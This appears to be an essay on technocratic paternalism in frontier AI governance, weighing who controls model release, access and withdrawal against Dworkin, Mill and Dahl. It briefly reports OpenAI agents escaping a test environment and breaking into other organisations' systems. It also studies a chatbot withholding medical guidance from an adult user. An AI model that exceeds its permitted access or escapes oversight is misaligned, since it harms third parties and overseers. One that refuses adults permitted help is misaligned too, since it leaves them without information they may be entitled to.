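# Technocratic paternalism in AI governance: expert control of powerful models and the democratic response

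## Which decisions are at issue and who makes them now

The charge of technocratic paternalism in AI governance is that a small number of company leaders, specialists and officials control the most capable AI models, justify that control by their knowledge, and say they use it for the good of people who had no part in the choice. It is hard to discuss what gives anyone the right to control a model before establishing who controls it, because that control consists of several decisions made by different people.

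The dispute is over frontier models, which are general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day. This definition follows *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critique that the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, published in August 2026. Because the most advanced models keep improving, a model can be at the frontier one year and well behind it the next. The think tank names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders in the United States, and lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the other developers.

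In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release its most capable model, Mythos, and instead offered it to about 50 vetted partners. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, the political scientist Allison Stanger (2026) granted that this may well have been the responsible course, but objected that a private firm made the choice alone, without public deliberation or accountability.

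Withholding a model is one of at least seven decisions about it. The others include whether to train it, how dangerous it is, who may use it, what rules its behaviour should follow, whether to publish its weights and whether to withdraw it. Even this list is coarse. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that a release follows potentially hundreds of earlier choices, such as which incidents staff class as minor. In May 2026, OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from AI agents under test, but they did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

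### Training a model and judging its risks

A developer in the United States needs no federal licence to train a frontier model. The main constraint on the decision to train is the developer's own safety framework, which sets out the capabilities it considers dangerous, how it tests for them, what safeguards it will have at each level, and who signs off.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's specialists draft a risk report every three to six months, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic created to look after interests beyond those of shareholders, learn of the decision afterwards. The report needs their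 approval only if a major part of the case for going ahead is a marginal-risk argument, which holds that the company's models add relatively little to dangers that other developers' models already create.

The company also sets the conditions under which it would stop. Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with plans for itself and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It reasoned that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be correct, but the officers and directors of one company accepted the argument on everyone's behalf.

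Judging risk is more of a specialist's job, and the gap between advising and deciding is clearest here. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that improves AI. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results for each model within the framework's scope, but it can only recommend deployment, more evaluation or stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members and makes the final decision, without the group's participation if necessary. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remains the foundation of its approach, alongside a newer document written for Californian and European law.

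Some of these judgments are close calls. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded in the same notice that reaching that conclusion now required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

Outside evaluators take part mostly by invitation. OpenAI brings in third parties when it thinks a deployment warrants deeper testing. Anthropic must commission a full external review only if a risk report covers a model above the company's threshold for automated AI research and omits information readers would need to judge the risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, called the capability threshold a very high bar. Since April 2026 the Trust can also ask for a review. The reviewers may publish their disagreement, but they have no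 power to delay anything. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same access as an employee. This would let evaluators see far more but would not change who makes the decisions.

Governments have begun to assess risks themselves. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported agreements in May under which the US Department of Commerce would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A month later, President Trump assigned the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence service, to determine which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". The benchmark for that decision is classified.

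### Release and access

At OpenAI, the chief executive decides whether to release a model, and the board may reverse that decision. In the summer of 2026, the government also influenced the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a preview for a small group of partners. On 8 July, news came that the administration had approved a broad launch.

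The government formally had no such power. The president's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a voluntary scheme in which developers could give officials up to 30 days of access to a covered model before other trusted partners received it, and stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models. The Center for American Progress, a critic of this administration, argues that these steps together amount to de facto licensing, but OpenAI described its own decision as a response to a request. The dates support the weaker claim that OpenAI knew what had just happened to a competitor when it agreed. In China the arrangement is openly compulsory, and the internet regulator reviews models before they reach the public, as Stanger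 notes.

Structured access is a middle option between fully releasing a model and not releasing it at all. People use the model through a service that the developer controls and never receive the model itself. The developer can then check identities, limit usage, watch for abuse and give different customers different permissions. OpenAI's closest term for the vetting involved is "trust-based access". In a 2024 plan, Anthropic proposed that when partners need its usual safeguards adjusted, it would judge them on their overall trustworthiness and the benefit of what they intend to do.

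Until mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own early users. Anthropic selected partners for Mythos through an initiative called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a July CNBC report that both lists now required government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two unnamed sources disputed that. If the sources were right, control over who may use the strongest models passed from one unelected group to another within about three months, and users had no say in either case.

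The rules for the government's side remain hard to examine because officials did not publish the framework they finalised in August. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the large companies had read it but that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Conner (2026), who also wrote the think tank's critique, found in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unpublished in mid-October.

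### Behaviour, weights and withdrawal

Companies also write the rules on what a model refuses, whose instructions it follows and whether it accepts correction. Microsoft's AI division published a draft code of conduct for its models on 14 September 2026. Under the draft, a model must never resist correction or shutdown, expand its scope without authorisation, adopt goals that nobody gave it, or hide its reasoning from human auditors. The public had six weeks to comment, and Microsoft kept the decision on what to do with the comments. Officials have also tried to influence these rules, for instance through an executive order against what the administration calls "woke AI".

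A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and whoever has them can run the model. Publishing them, known as open weights, lets anyone run and alter the model on their own machines. The developer decides whether to do this, as DeepSeek did with its R1 model in January 2025. Publication gives users more control than any other decision on the list. It is also practically irreversible, and it ends the developer's ability to supervise use. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that once weights are public, there is no company in which to place a supervisor. The hardware is also becoming ordinary. Stanger cites a chip announced in May 2026 that can run a model approaching frontier capability on a home computer.

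Withdrawal is possible only for models that the developer still hosts. Kerry's *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the government directed Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic then pulled Fable 5 entirely, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). The withdrawal went further than the order, so neither officials nor the company made the decision alone. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, which Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described as part of a volatile approach. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the department kept the power to revoke access again.

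Users make very few of these decisions. They choose whether and how to use a model within the limits that others set. A hospital or bank that builds on a model also makes consequential choices about its own patients or customers. Users can change provider, but Stanger points out that a person's history with one company's system does not move with them.

### Rule by experts and rule for people's own good

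The phrase "technocratic paternalism" joins two ideas that can occur separately. Technocracy is rule by people whose authority rests on expertise rather than on election or consent. Paternalism is interfering with people for their own good without their consent.

The NSA's role is a case of expert rule without paternalism. An unelected intelligence official uses a technical test that the public cannot see to decide which models fall under the scheme. But the aim is to protect computer systems from attack, including those of rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A software firm left off the list of early partners loses something for the sake of other people's security, not to save it from its own mistakes.

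Britain's seat belt law is an example of paternalism without expert rule. Since 1983 it has required people in the front seats of cars to wear seat belts. The law is paternalistic on most accounts because it mainly protects the people it compels. Specialists gave advice, but elected members of Parliament made the decision, and voters could remove them for it.

The complaints about paternalism and technocracy need different replies. A company can answer the first by showing that its restriction protects third parties, but this does not show that the company was the right body to decide. A popular vote on the same restriction would answer the complaint about technocracy, but a person whom the majority restrains for their own good could still object. The company frameworks described above concern mass casualties and economic catastrophe, so the charge of paternalism applies to them less than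 the charge of technocracy does.

### Developers, scientists and officials

"Expert" covers people in different positions. Developers know their own models best but have a financial stake in decisions about them. Their specialists do not always agree with the company's course, or prevail when they disagree. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests the company's safety methods, said in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligent AI aligned with human intentions. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the laboratories were "gambling with our lives", days before the industry's leaders called for a slower pace that month. When a chief executive can overrule the safety staff, "rule by managers with expert advice" describes these companies more accurately than "rule by experts".

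Independent scientists have less access and, if the arrangements work, less to gain. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established, examined the OpenAI agents' escape from their test environment. The panel warned that stopping one such incident offers no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems, but it has no power to act on that warning. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a general pattern in which companies build the systems and make the decisions, evaluators can examine the systems and issue warnings, and governments can regulate only within their own borders.

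Public officials can compel developers to act, and in a democracy they answer, however indirectly, to voters. But they depend on developers for much of their information, and they have political interests. The Center for American Progress accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate, but distrusts them because the administration that imposed them was already fighting Anthropic in court.

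An argument about one of these groups may therefore fail for another. A developer's commercial interest is a reason to doubt its verdict on its own product, but this objection does not apply to a UN panel that sells nothing. The developer's best claim to decide is its close knowledge of the model, which an NSA director does not have. The director's authority comes from an elected president, unlike that of a laboratory's chief executive, but the public can hardly judge how the director uses it while the benchmark stays classified.

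## When a restriction on AI is paternalistic

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin set out the usual definition of paternalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. On his account, a person or institution acts paternalistically towards someone, by doing something or by failing to do it, if three conditions hold:

1. The act or omission interferes with that person's liberty or autonomy.
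2. The person has not consented to it.
3. The only reason for it is to improve the person's welfare, or otherwise to promote their interests, values or good.

Dworkin finds the interference condition the hardest to define. Force, lies and withholding information that someone has a right to are clear cases. But he imagines a father who does not trust one child with money and leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in that child's interests. The child had no legal claim to an inheritance, so the father does not seem to have interfered with anything. The consent condition is easier to meet, since the person need not have refused and may not even know what is happening. Grill (2012), in *Paternalism*, points out that most definitions depend on the motive for an interference, so it can be paternalistic even if it does the person no good.

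This definition leaves open whether paternalism is wrong. A seat belt law, for example, can meet all of Dworkin's conditions and still be worth having. In the best-known argument against paternalism, *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill held that society may coerce a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, never just for the adult's own good. He thought that making choices develops character, and that people usually know their own interests best and care about them most. In the 1960s the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that this was too optimistic, because people overlook consequences, act on passing desires and fall for subtle manipulation.

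### Hard and soft paternalism

Mill allowed bystanders to hold back someone about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn them. In Dworkin's version, the walker speaks only Japanese and nobody can explain the danger. A soft paternalist would stop the walker just long enough to find out whether they know about the danger, then let them cross if they still wanted to. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop even a walker who understands the danger.

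Most liberals accept soft paternalism and reject the hard kind, so they have to decide how voluntary a choice must be before others have to respect it. Voluntariness comes in degrees, depending on how well informed and calm people are and how free they are from pressure and compulsion. Some philosophers also require more of it when more is at stake. Anyone who wants to restrict people can therefore present a hard restriction as a soft one by treating every choice they dislike as a sign of confusion. Grill replies that anyone who infers incapacity only from the bad consequences of a choice is imposing their own standards of reasonableness, which is certainly paternalistic even if it is sometimes permissible.

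### Paternalism as a judgement of competence

Some philosophers object more to the judgement behind a paternalistic restriction than to the loss of an option. Seana Shiffrin argues that paternalists substitute their own judgement or agency for someone else's, in a matter that is properly that person's to control, because they regard their own as superior. As Ben-Moshe notes in *Internal and External Paternalism*, she doubts that the act must also be for the person's own good. Jonathan Quong defines paternalism as an attempt to benefit someone that rests on a low opinion of their ability to manage their own affairs. His definition doesn't require a loss of liberty, so it would include an aunt who gives her nephew a book token because she expects him to waste cash.

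These accounts apply well to AI companies, which mostly restrict people by declining to provide something. A user with no right to a service may still resent the reason for being refused it. But Grill doubts that the insult matters much morally. If it did, interfering with someone on a whim would be better than interfering for their sake. The belief that one is better placed to help with a particular thing is also often accurate and harmless. A hiker who cannot give up smoking, for example, may have a friend who finds it easy to throw the cigarettes into a stream. Company rules raise a further difficulty, because they apply to millions of people at once and whoever wrote them had no opinion of any particular user.

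### Five restrictions

The table applies Dworkin's conditions to five kinds of restriction on AI.

| Restriction | Interferes with liberty or autonomy? | Without consent? | For the good of the people restricted? | Paternalistic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot refuses an adult medical information | Yes, if the adult has a right to it | Yes, unless the user chose the setting | Yes, if the aim is to protect the user | Probably |
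| A developer withholds a model that could help attack computer systems | Perhaps, for would-be users | Yes | No, it protects the owners and users of those systems | No |
| A company retires a companion model for users' wellbeing | Doubtful, since users have no clear claim to it | Yes | Yes | On Quong's account, but doubtful on Dworkin's |
| A service checks users' ages | Yes, slightly | Often | Yes for children, no for adults | Towards children only |
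| Governments or developers slow AI for everyone's sake | Yes, for developers and for users who must wait | Yes, for many | Partly | Only as far as the aim is to protect people who would accept the risk |

The chatbot refusal comes closest to a textbook case of paternalism. In March 2026, *Adaptive Capitulation* (Lee, 2026) tested how three commercial models respond to a distressed user who has just turned thirty. In one version of the script, the user asks how to lose weight, mentions appetite suppressants and perhaps cosmetic surgery, and hopes that people will then stop looking down on them. Lee sent this conversation to each model 100 times. GPT 5.4 and Grok 4.1 gave advice that supported the plan every time. Claude 4.6 never did, and it gave no medical guidance. In 96 of its 100 runs, it turned the conversation towards the distress behind the question. Because the wording never changed,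 these numbers measure how consistently each model handled one script. They are weak evidence of how often real users meet a refusal, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

Any paternalism here is the developer's, because it trained the model to refuse. The user did not agree to go without an answer, and the refusal was apparently meant for the user's own good. It is unclear whether an adult has a right to get this information from a chatbot when a pharmacist or a search engine could also supply it. Dworkin accepts that a question like this may need a moral answer before anyone can apply his definition. The developer's motive also matters. A developer that trains a model to refuse because it fears lawsuits is protecting itself and is not being paternalistic, even though the user reads the same reply.

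A soft paternalist would want the model to ask questions first, and Claude did. In a version of the script about buying a designer bag, it averaged four questions per reply. Such questions work like the pause at the bridge only if a user who answers sensibly then gets the information, and Lee's script ended before that could happen.

Claude's defenders might add that it was questioning the user's means, not their ends. The user wanted respect, and weight loss may not bring it. Dworkin calls this weak paternalism, as opposed to strong paternalism, which overrides people's ends. Ben-Moshe similarly argues that interference is easier to justify when it is based on the person's own deeper values. His example is a newly paralysed rider who asks doctors to disconnect his ventilator, two years after telling his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. The doctors have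 evidence of what he has long valued, while a chatbot three messages into a conversation with a stranger has almost no such evidence.

GPT and Grok usually challenged the user's reasoning and then helped anyway. Mill would not have objected, since he approved of people arguing with one another about how to live. Lee is more critical, because a distressed user may take in the advice and ignore the warning. Lee proposes that models give a supportive reply and invite the user once to look at the problem differently. Grill makes a better argument for protection than Lee does. The people who gain most from benevolent interference tend to be those who choose worst when left alone, and people who choose badly in one area tend to do so in others. A rule against all such interference therefore favours people who are already better off.

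One way to avoid the conflict is to let users decide how much guidance they want. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to hold them to their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets those goals. Staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic helped write the paper. Under its proposal, one person could choose a model that follows instructions and another could choose one that encourages long-term development. The philosophical precedent is Odysseus, who told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore him when he begged for release. The sailors were not paternalistic, because he had consented in advance. A setting buried in a menu, or a default that nobody noticed, would be much weaker evidence of consent. Developers would also still decide which settings to offer.

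Whether withholding a model that could help attack computer systems is paternalistic depends on the developer's reason. Knowing that a developer gave a model only to selected companies, as Mother Jones (2026) reported of OpenAI in April, is not enough to classify the restriction. If the developer withholds the model because strangers could use it to break into hospitals and banks, it is restricting some people to protect others. Dworkin's third condition then fails, so the restriction is not paternalistic in the strict sense.

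A restriction on cyberattack tools is not even what Dworkin calls impure paternalism, in which the people who lose an option include some who are not the ones being protected. A ban on making cigarettes restricts manufacturers to protect smokers, and it is still paternalistic because smokers consent to the harm. The victims of a cyberattack do not consent, so a restriction on the tools is like a rule against air pollution, which Dworkin contrasts with the cigarette ban.

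The other attempt starts from the fact that the same people may be both restricted and protected. A bank that cannot use the model is also safer from criminals who might have used it. Grill answers that laws against theft and assault also limit everyone's liberty for everyone's benefit, but each person benefits because the law restrains other people, and hardly anyone regards such laws as paternalistic.

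Decisions often have several motives. Drink-driving laws, for example, protect drunk drivers as well as everybody else on the road. Grill describes an approach that handles this by applying the word "paternalistic" to reasons instead of actions. In practice, the test is whether a restriction is still justified after setting aside every reason that appeals to the restricted person's own good. Many limits on dangerous capabilities would pass. They could still be excessive, secret or self-serving, or leave people subject to a power they cannot check, but those objections are not about paternalism.

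Retiring a companion model would affect many people. Fortune (2025) reported a survey of 1,012 American adults in which nearly one in three said they had had an intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot. The survey came from a counselling business and the figure is surprisingly high, but even a small fraction of it would be millions of people. Suppose a company retires such a model because it believes users have become too dependent on it. The company resembles Dworkin's father, since it stops giving users something they could not demand. The comparison is imperfect, because the users have built habits and attachments around the model for months, while the child never had the money. On Quong's account the company is clearly paternalistic, because it acts on a low opinion of users' ability to look after themselves. Retiring the model to save money would not be paternalistic, even though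 users would lose just as much.

Age checks are paternalistic towards children but not towards the adults who must prove their age. In August 2025 parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, after the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, who had allegedly discussed methods with ChatGPT. Few people object to paternalism that protects children from such harm, and Mill himself excluded children from his rule. Adults who must prove their age are inconvenienced for the children's sake. Grill would count this inconvenience as a side effect, which might still make the policy unjust if it were severe enough. An adult whom the system mistakes for a child has a stronger grievance, because the service then restricts them supposedly for their own good.

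### Whether a whole public can be treated paternalistically

Slowing AI for everyone's sake is harder to classify, because it would protect people who don't want the risk but delay benefits for those who would willingly accept it. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a global slowdown in September 2026, and that Altman and other executives agreed.

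Suppose a country votes to accept the risks of faster AI development in return for earlier medical advances, but officials and companies slow it down because they think the voters have misjudged their own interests. Dworkin wrote his conditions for individuals, but they can be extended to this case. The officials and companies have interfered with the public's autonomy, which is its ability to govern itself, without its consent and for what they take to be its own good. They also have a low opinion of the public's competence, as in Quong's account of paternalism, so the idea of collective paternalism makes sense.

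A restriction on AI is much less clearly paternalistic when some members of a community reject the risk. Suppose 70 people in a community of 100 accept it and 30 do not. If the danger were a side effect of an experimental drug, the 70 could take the drug and the 30 could decline, and stopping the volunteers would be paternalistic. But an AI system that escapes human control would endanger all 100. A slowdown that aims to protect the 30 therefore prevents harm to others, which is the only ground for coercion that Mill accepts. Mill would not have seen the size of the majority as a reason to expose the 30, since he wrote partly to defend individuals against democratic governments and public opinion.

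Grill discusses the related case of a policy that some people welcome and others do not. Judging the policy by the policymakers' motive gives little guidance to policymakers who want to benefit everyone. The approach based on reasons is more useful here. A slowdown avoids paternalism if the benefit to the people who want it is large enough, on its own, to justify the burden on the rest. It might not meet this condition, because some of the 70 may be ill and may die waiting for a treatment that faster progress would have produced. Someone who defends the slowdown by telling them that it makes them safer too is again giving a paternalistic reason.

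There is a serious objection to giving so much weight to the 30 who voted against the risk. If a shared risk needed everyone's consent, one person could veto a dam, a motorway or a power station. Democracies let majorities settle such questions, and most people accept that a vote can have authority over those who lost it, even though they didn't consent to the result. Officials who overrule the 70 who accepted the risk may well be taking a decision that belonged to the voters. That would be wrong even if the officials only aimed to protect the 30, because they would not have had the right to decide.

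In any case, the vote would exclude many people, including children and people in other countries, who might be exposed to the same system. The same problem makes Laukkonen and colleagues' proposal less convincing when they extend it from individual users to communities, since a community that chooses the goals of its AI systems also chooses them for members who wanted something else.

Collective paternalism is therefore possible but probably rare in a pure form. Either almost everyone exposed to a risk must accept it, which opinion polls are unlikely to show, or the decision-makers must be acting for the sake of the people who accept it. Most arguments for slowing AI also appeal to the interests of people who do not accept the risk.

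### Imposing a risk without consent

Altman argued against too much protection in October 2026, when asked on Politico's *Decoded* podcast how OpenAI's view of regulation differed from Anthropic's. He said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and for the sake of "people having the agency". He would not give up those benefits in exchange for a guarantee of no major hacks, scams or other misuse, because he expected people to do far more good than harm. He also warned that severe restrictions could go "horribly wrong" by denying people power over their own future. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Altman would accept "bounded risks" that people understand, but not catastrophic ones.

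Altman also argued against a more extreme form of expert control, in which one laboratory would hold AI because it is so dangerous and share out the gains. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”*, reports that he understood this view but called it "a completely unacceptable trade-off". An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company's proposed rules would apply only to frontier models.

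Altman's statement combines two arguments. The appeal to agency is a traditional argument against paternalism, and it works well for risks that users take with their own lives, such as acting on medical information from a chatbot. It does not work for hacks and scams, whose victims are usually other people. To justify those harms, Altman has to rely on his other argument, that the total good will greatly exceed the total harm. That may be true, but some people would bear losses so that others could gain.

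The obvious reply is that the people harmed did not choose the risk. OpenAI's models had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and of the Australian government, and neither had agreed to have the technology's abilities tested on them. Dworkin distinguishes smokers from people who breathe polluted air, and a scam victim who has never used AI belongs with the second group.

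Kurt Cobb made a different objection in Resilience's *Altman to humanity* (2026). He argued that people should abandon any product with a nonzero chance of destroying civilisation, however great its benefits, and pointed out that Altman himself had called that risk "nonzero". This exposes a tension in Altman's position, because he rejects catastrophic risks but leads a company whose work he thinks may carry one. However, Cobb's rule is too strict to settle the matter. Giving up AI might also carry a tiny chance of catastrophe, for instance by leaving people less able to stop a pandemic, and a rule that forbids both options cannot help anyone choose between them. The rule also leaves no role for consent, since it would forbid the gamble even if everyone on Earth had agreed to it.

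Imposing a risk on people without their consent looks like paternalism in reverse, since it exposes them to dangers they would refuse instead of keeping them from dangers they would accept. In both cases, someone else decides how much danger they live with. Someone who believes people should control the risks to their own lives can therefore consistently object both to a chatbot that withholds medical facts from adults and to the release of a model that helps criminals attack hospitals.

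The symmetry is incomplete, because Mill's rule forbids the state to protect competent adults from themselves but allows it to protect them from others. People who impose risks on third parties therefore cannot defend themselves by objecting to paternalism. Imposing a risk can even be paternalistic itself. Suppose a company tells a woman who wants nothing to do with AI that the danger is worth it for her, because she will have better medicine and more control over her future. If that is why it goes ahead, it is overriding her judgement about her own life for her own good. Companies also have other motives, including profit and the benefit of willing customers, so the charge of paternalism would cover only part of what they do.

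Nobody could live by a rule that required consent to every risk. Drivers endanger pedestrians every day without asking them. This is tolerable because the danger to each person is small, most people gain from the roads, and public authorities set the speed limits and can change them. Altman tries to separate tolerable dangers from intolerable ones by distinguishing bounded risks from catastrophic ones, and some such line is necessary. But OpenAI's framework sets the threshold for severe harm at thousands of casualties or enormous economic damage. If that is roughly the boundary Altman has in mind, an attack that killed a few dozen hospital patients would fall well below it, and the patients would have had no say in where OpenAI drew the line.

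## The argument that those who know most should decide

Most limits on frontier models protect third parties, so the people who set them can usually answer the charge of paternalism. They still have to explain why the limits are theirs to set. Their best explanation rests on what they know:

1. A mistake about a frontier model could be catastrophic and impossible to undo.
2. Judging that risk takes knowledge that few people have.
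3. Publishing some of that knowledge would be dangerous.
4. Some decisions cannot wait for a public debate.
5. So the people who have the knowledge should decide.

Someone can accept this argument without thinking that non-experts are foolish. A heart surgeon who has never trained a neural network might agree with all of it and be happy to stay out of the decision.

### Guardianship and epistocracy

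In the *Republic*, Plato argued that the best regime would come about only when philosophers became kings or kings took up philosophy. The political scientist Robert Dahl (1985), in *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture taken from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship*, called this idea guardianship, meaning rule by a minority with superior knowledge and the will to pursue the public good. He found versions of it in Confucius and in Lenin's account of the party as a vanguard that understands the laws of history. Dahl used nuclear weapons as his test case because he thought that probably no other policy gave guardianship better support.

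Dahl rejected guardianship, but he believed that Americans already lived under it on nuclear weapons. He wrote that citizens had "turned over to a small group of people decisions of incalculable importance", in a passage from the book that Foreign Policy In Focus reproduces. He thought a democracy could delegate difficult decisions to experts as long as citizens knew enough to set safe terms. If they did not, they had given up their authority rather than delegated it, and guardians ruled behind democratic forms. Frontier AI fits this description fairly well, except that nobody gave Anthropic authority over the release of Mythos. The company could reply that it owns the model, but that argument does not rest on expertise.

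Modern defenders of rule by the knowledgeable usually propose something milder than rule by philosopher kings. The philosopher David Estlund used "epistocracy", from the Greek word for knowledge, to mean government by the wise in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003). The word now covers any system that gives more political power to people who know more. John Stuart Mill proposed a moderate version in which every citizen would have at least one vote and the highly educated would have several.

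The best-known current defender of this argument is the philosopher Jason Brennan. In an article for the Los Angeles Times (2016), he described several forms of epistocracy. A country might give extra votes to citizens who pass a test of basic political knowledge, or let only those citizens vote. It might also draw 10,000 citizens by lot before each election and let them vote after some training. Brennan would keep judicial review and a bill of rights, and he wants power spread widely because concentrating it invites abuse. Letting a handful of executives decide whether to release a model would not meet his conditions.

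Brennan makes his philosophical case in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011). If a jury ignores the evidence and convicts a defendant, he argues, the defendant has no duty to accept the verdict, even if it happens to be correct. He generalises this into a competence principle, which holds that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, through incompetent or morally unreasonable decisions. He applies the principle to officials and then to voters, who impose governments on people unable to opt out. One objection is that courts can screen twelve jurors fairly cheaply, while screening a whole electorate would be expensive and easy to abuse.

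Brennan's principle concerns decisions that a state enforces with threats, and a developer doesn't threaten anyone by releasing a model. But he defends it partly on the grounds that careless decisions expose people to undue risk, and a careless release can do that too. This objection would apply equally to a referendum on AI whose voters had paid no attention and to a company that rushed its safety tests to beat a competitor.

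### Catastrophe, secrecy and speed

High stakes are a reason to let experts decide only if experts make fewer serious mistakes. Dahl collected examples of such mistakes by nuclear specialists. The United States fitted its missiles with several independently targeted warheads each, and the Soviet Union did the same, as many critics had predicted from common sense. This made arms control harder, and the Pentagon later suggested that both sides go back to single warheads. He also noted that, as late as 1982, the warning centre of the American air defence command had no reliable emergency power supply.

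Dahl thought that ordinary people had an advantage in such cases because they believe in Murphy's law, that whatever can go wrong probably will. Some of that pessimism might have helped the OpenAI engineers who were slow to grasp what their agents' unauthorised traffic meant. But such rules of thumb look better in hindsight. Most odd traffic is presumably harmless, and an engineer who treated all of it as an emergency would have little time for other work.

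Nuclear weapons also raised the problem of expert knowledge that is dangerous to publish. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016), Dahl observed in 1953 that secrecy had given a few people control over decisions that affected more lives than any old-fashioned authoritarian leader's decisions probably ever had. Some knowledge about AI is similarly dangerous, such as the exact method a model used to break into a bank. This is a good reason to limit who sees the method, but a weaker reason to limit who decides how much risk of such break-ins is acceptable. People can discuss that risk without the technical details, and elected representatives can read the details in private. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the experts are right, as with the NSA's classified benchmark.

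The need for speed is the weakest part of the case for expert control. Michael Krepon pointed out in Arms Control Wonk that a nuclear crisis may leave too little time for any democratic process, so the outcome depends on one leader's temperament. Releasing a model is much slower. Anthropic writes its risk reports months apart, and the American government's voluntary scheme gives officials up to 30 days with a model. A parliamentary committee could hold hearings in that time. Competition may shorten the time available, but developers create much of the competitive pressure themselves.

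Someone might have only minutes to stop an AI agent that has escaped from a test. The public could authorise someone in advance to act in such an emergency, just as it lets a fire chief evacuate a building at once without giving the chief a general power to decide what people may build.

### Technical and moral competence

The claim that judging the risk takes rare knowledge is partly true. Dahl accepted that some decisions need technical knowledge that few people can reasonably acquire, but he objected that they also need moral judgement, which technical training does not supply. He asked, for example, whether a country may risk nuclear war to deter it, which targets it may attack, and whether surrender is ever better than fighting on. He saw no reason to think nuclear planners were especially good at such questions, and suspected that their work might even dull their moral sense.

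Dahl imagined two strategies to show how little expertise can settle. One offers a substantial chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but if war came, it would kill almost everyone in the United States. The other is much less likely to prevent war, but the war would kill about a quarter of the population. A specialist may be able to improve these estimates but cannot say which gamble is right, because that depends on how people weigh a smaller chance of total destruction against a larger chance of a war that kills fewer people.

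Frontier models raise the same difficulty. An engineer can test whether a model helps novices with a cyberattack and estimate how many more attacks would follow its release, but engineering cannot determine how many such attacks a society should accept in return for better medicine. OpenAI, for example, did not derive its threshold for severe harm from laboratory measurements.

Experts are not noticeably more consistent about risk, either. Dahl cited an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which a disease threatens to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, while the other has a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the first programme, but when the experimenters describe the same options in terms of deaths, most choose the second. This reversal is as common among sophisticated respondents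 as among naive ones.

A defender of expert control can reasonably reply that even if experts are no better than other people at moral judgement, they may be no worse, and they still know more about the technology. That seems like a reason to let them decide. But the argument works only if the experts would weigh the outcomes roughly as everyone else would. Dahl doubted that rulers could be trusted to do this, and quoted Mill's view that people's interests are safe only when they can defend those interests themselves.

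Another possibility is to train the experts in ethics, as Plato intended, and some companies do hire philosophers. Dahl objected that no discipline combines the moral and technical understanding that governing requires, and that nobody has found a satisfactory way to select expert rulers or remove the bad ones. He proposed testing anyone who claimed to have mastered such a discipline by having them set out their policies in a dozen fields and asking specialists in each field to assess the results.

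Estimating risks and deciding which to accept overlap in practice, although Dahl's distinction might suggest leaving the first to experts and the second to the public. Anthropic's finding on automated AI research, for example, relied on subjective assessments. How cautious to be under that much doubt is partly a moral choice, so the company cannot defend the whole judgement as a technical one. If the public received only the final estimate, it would not see that choice.

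### Being right and being in charge

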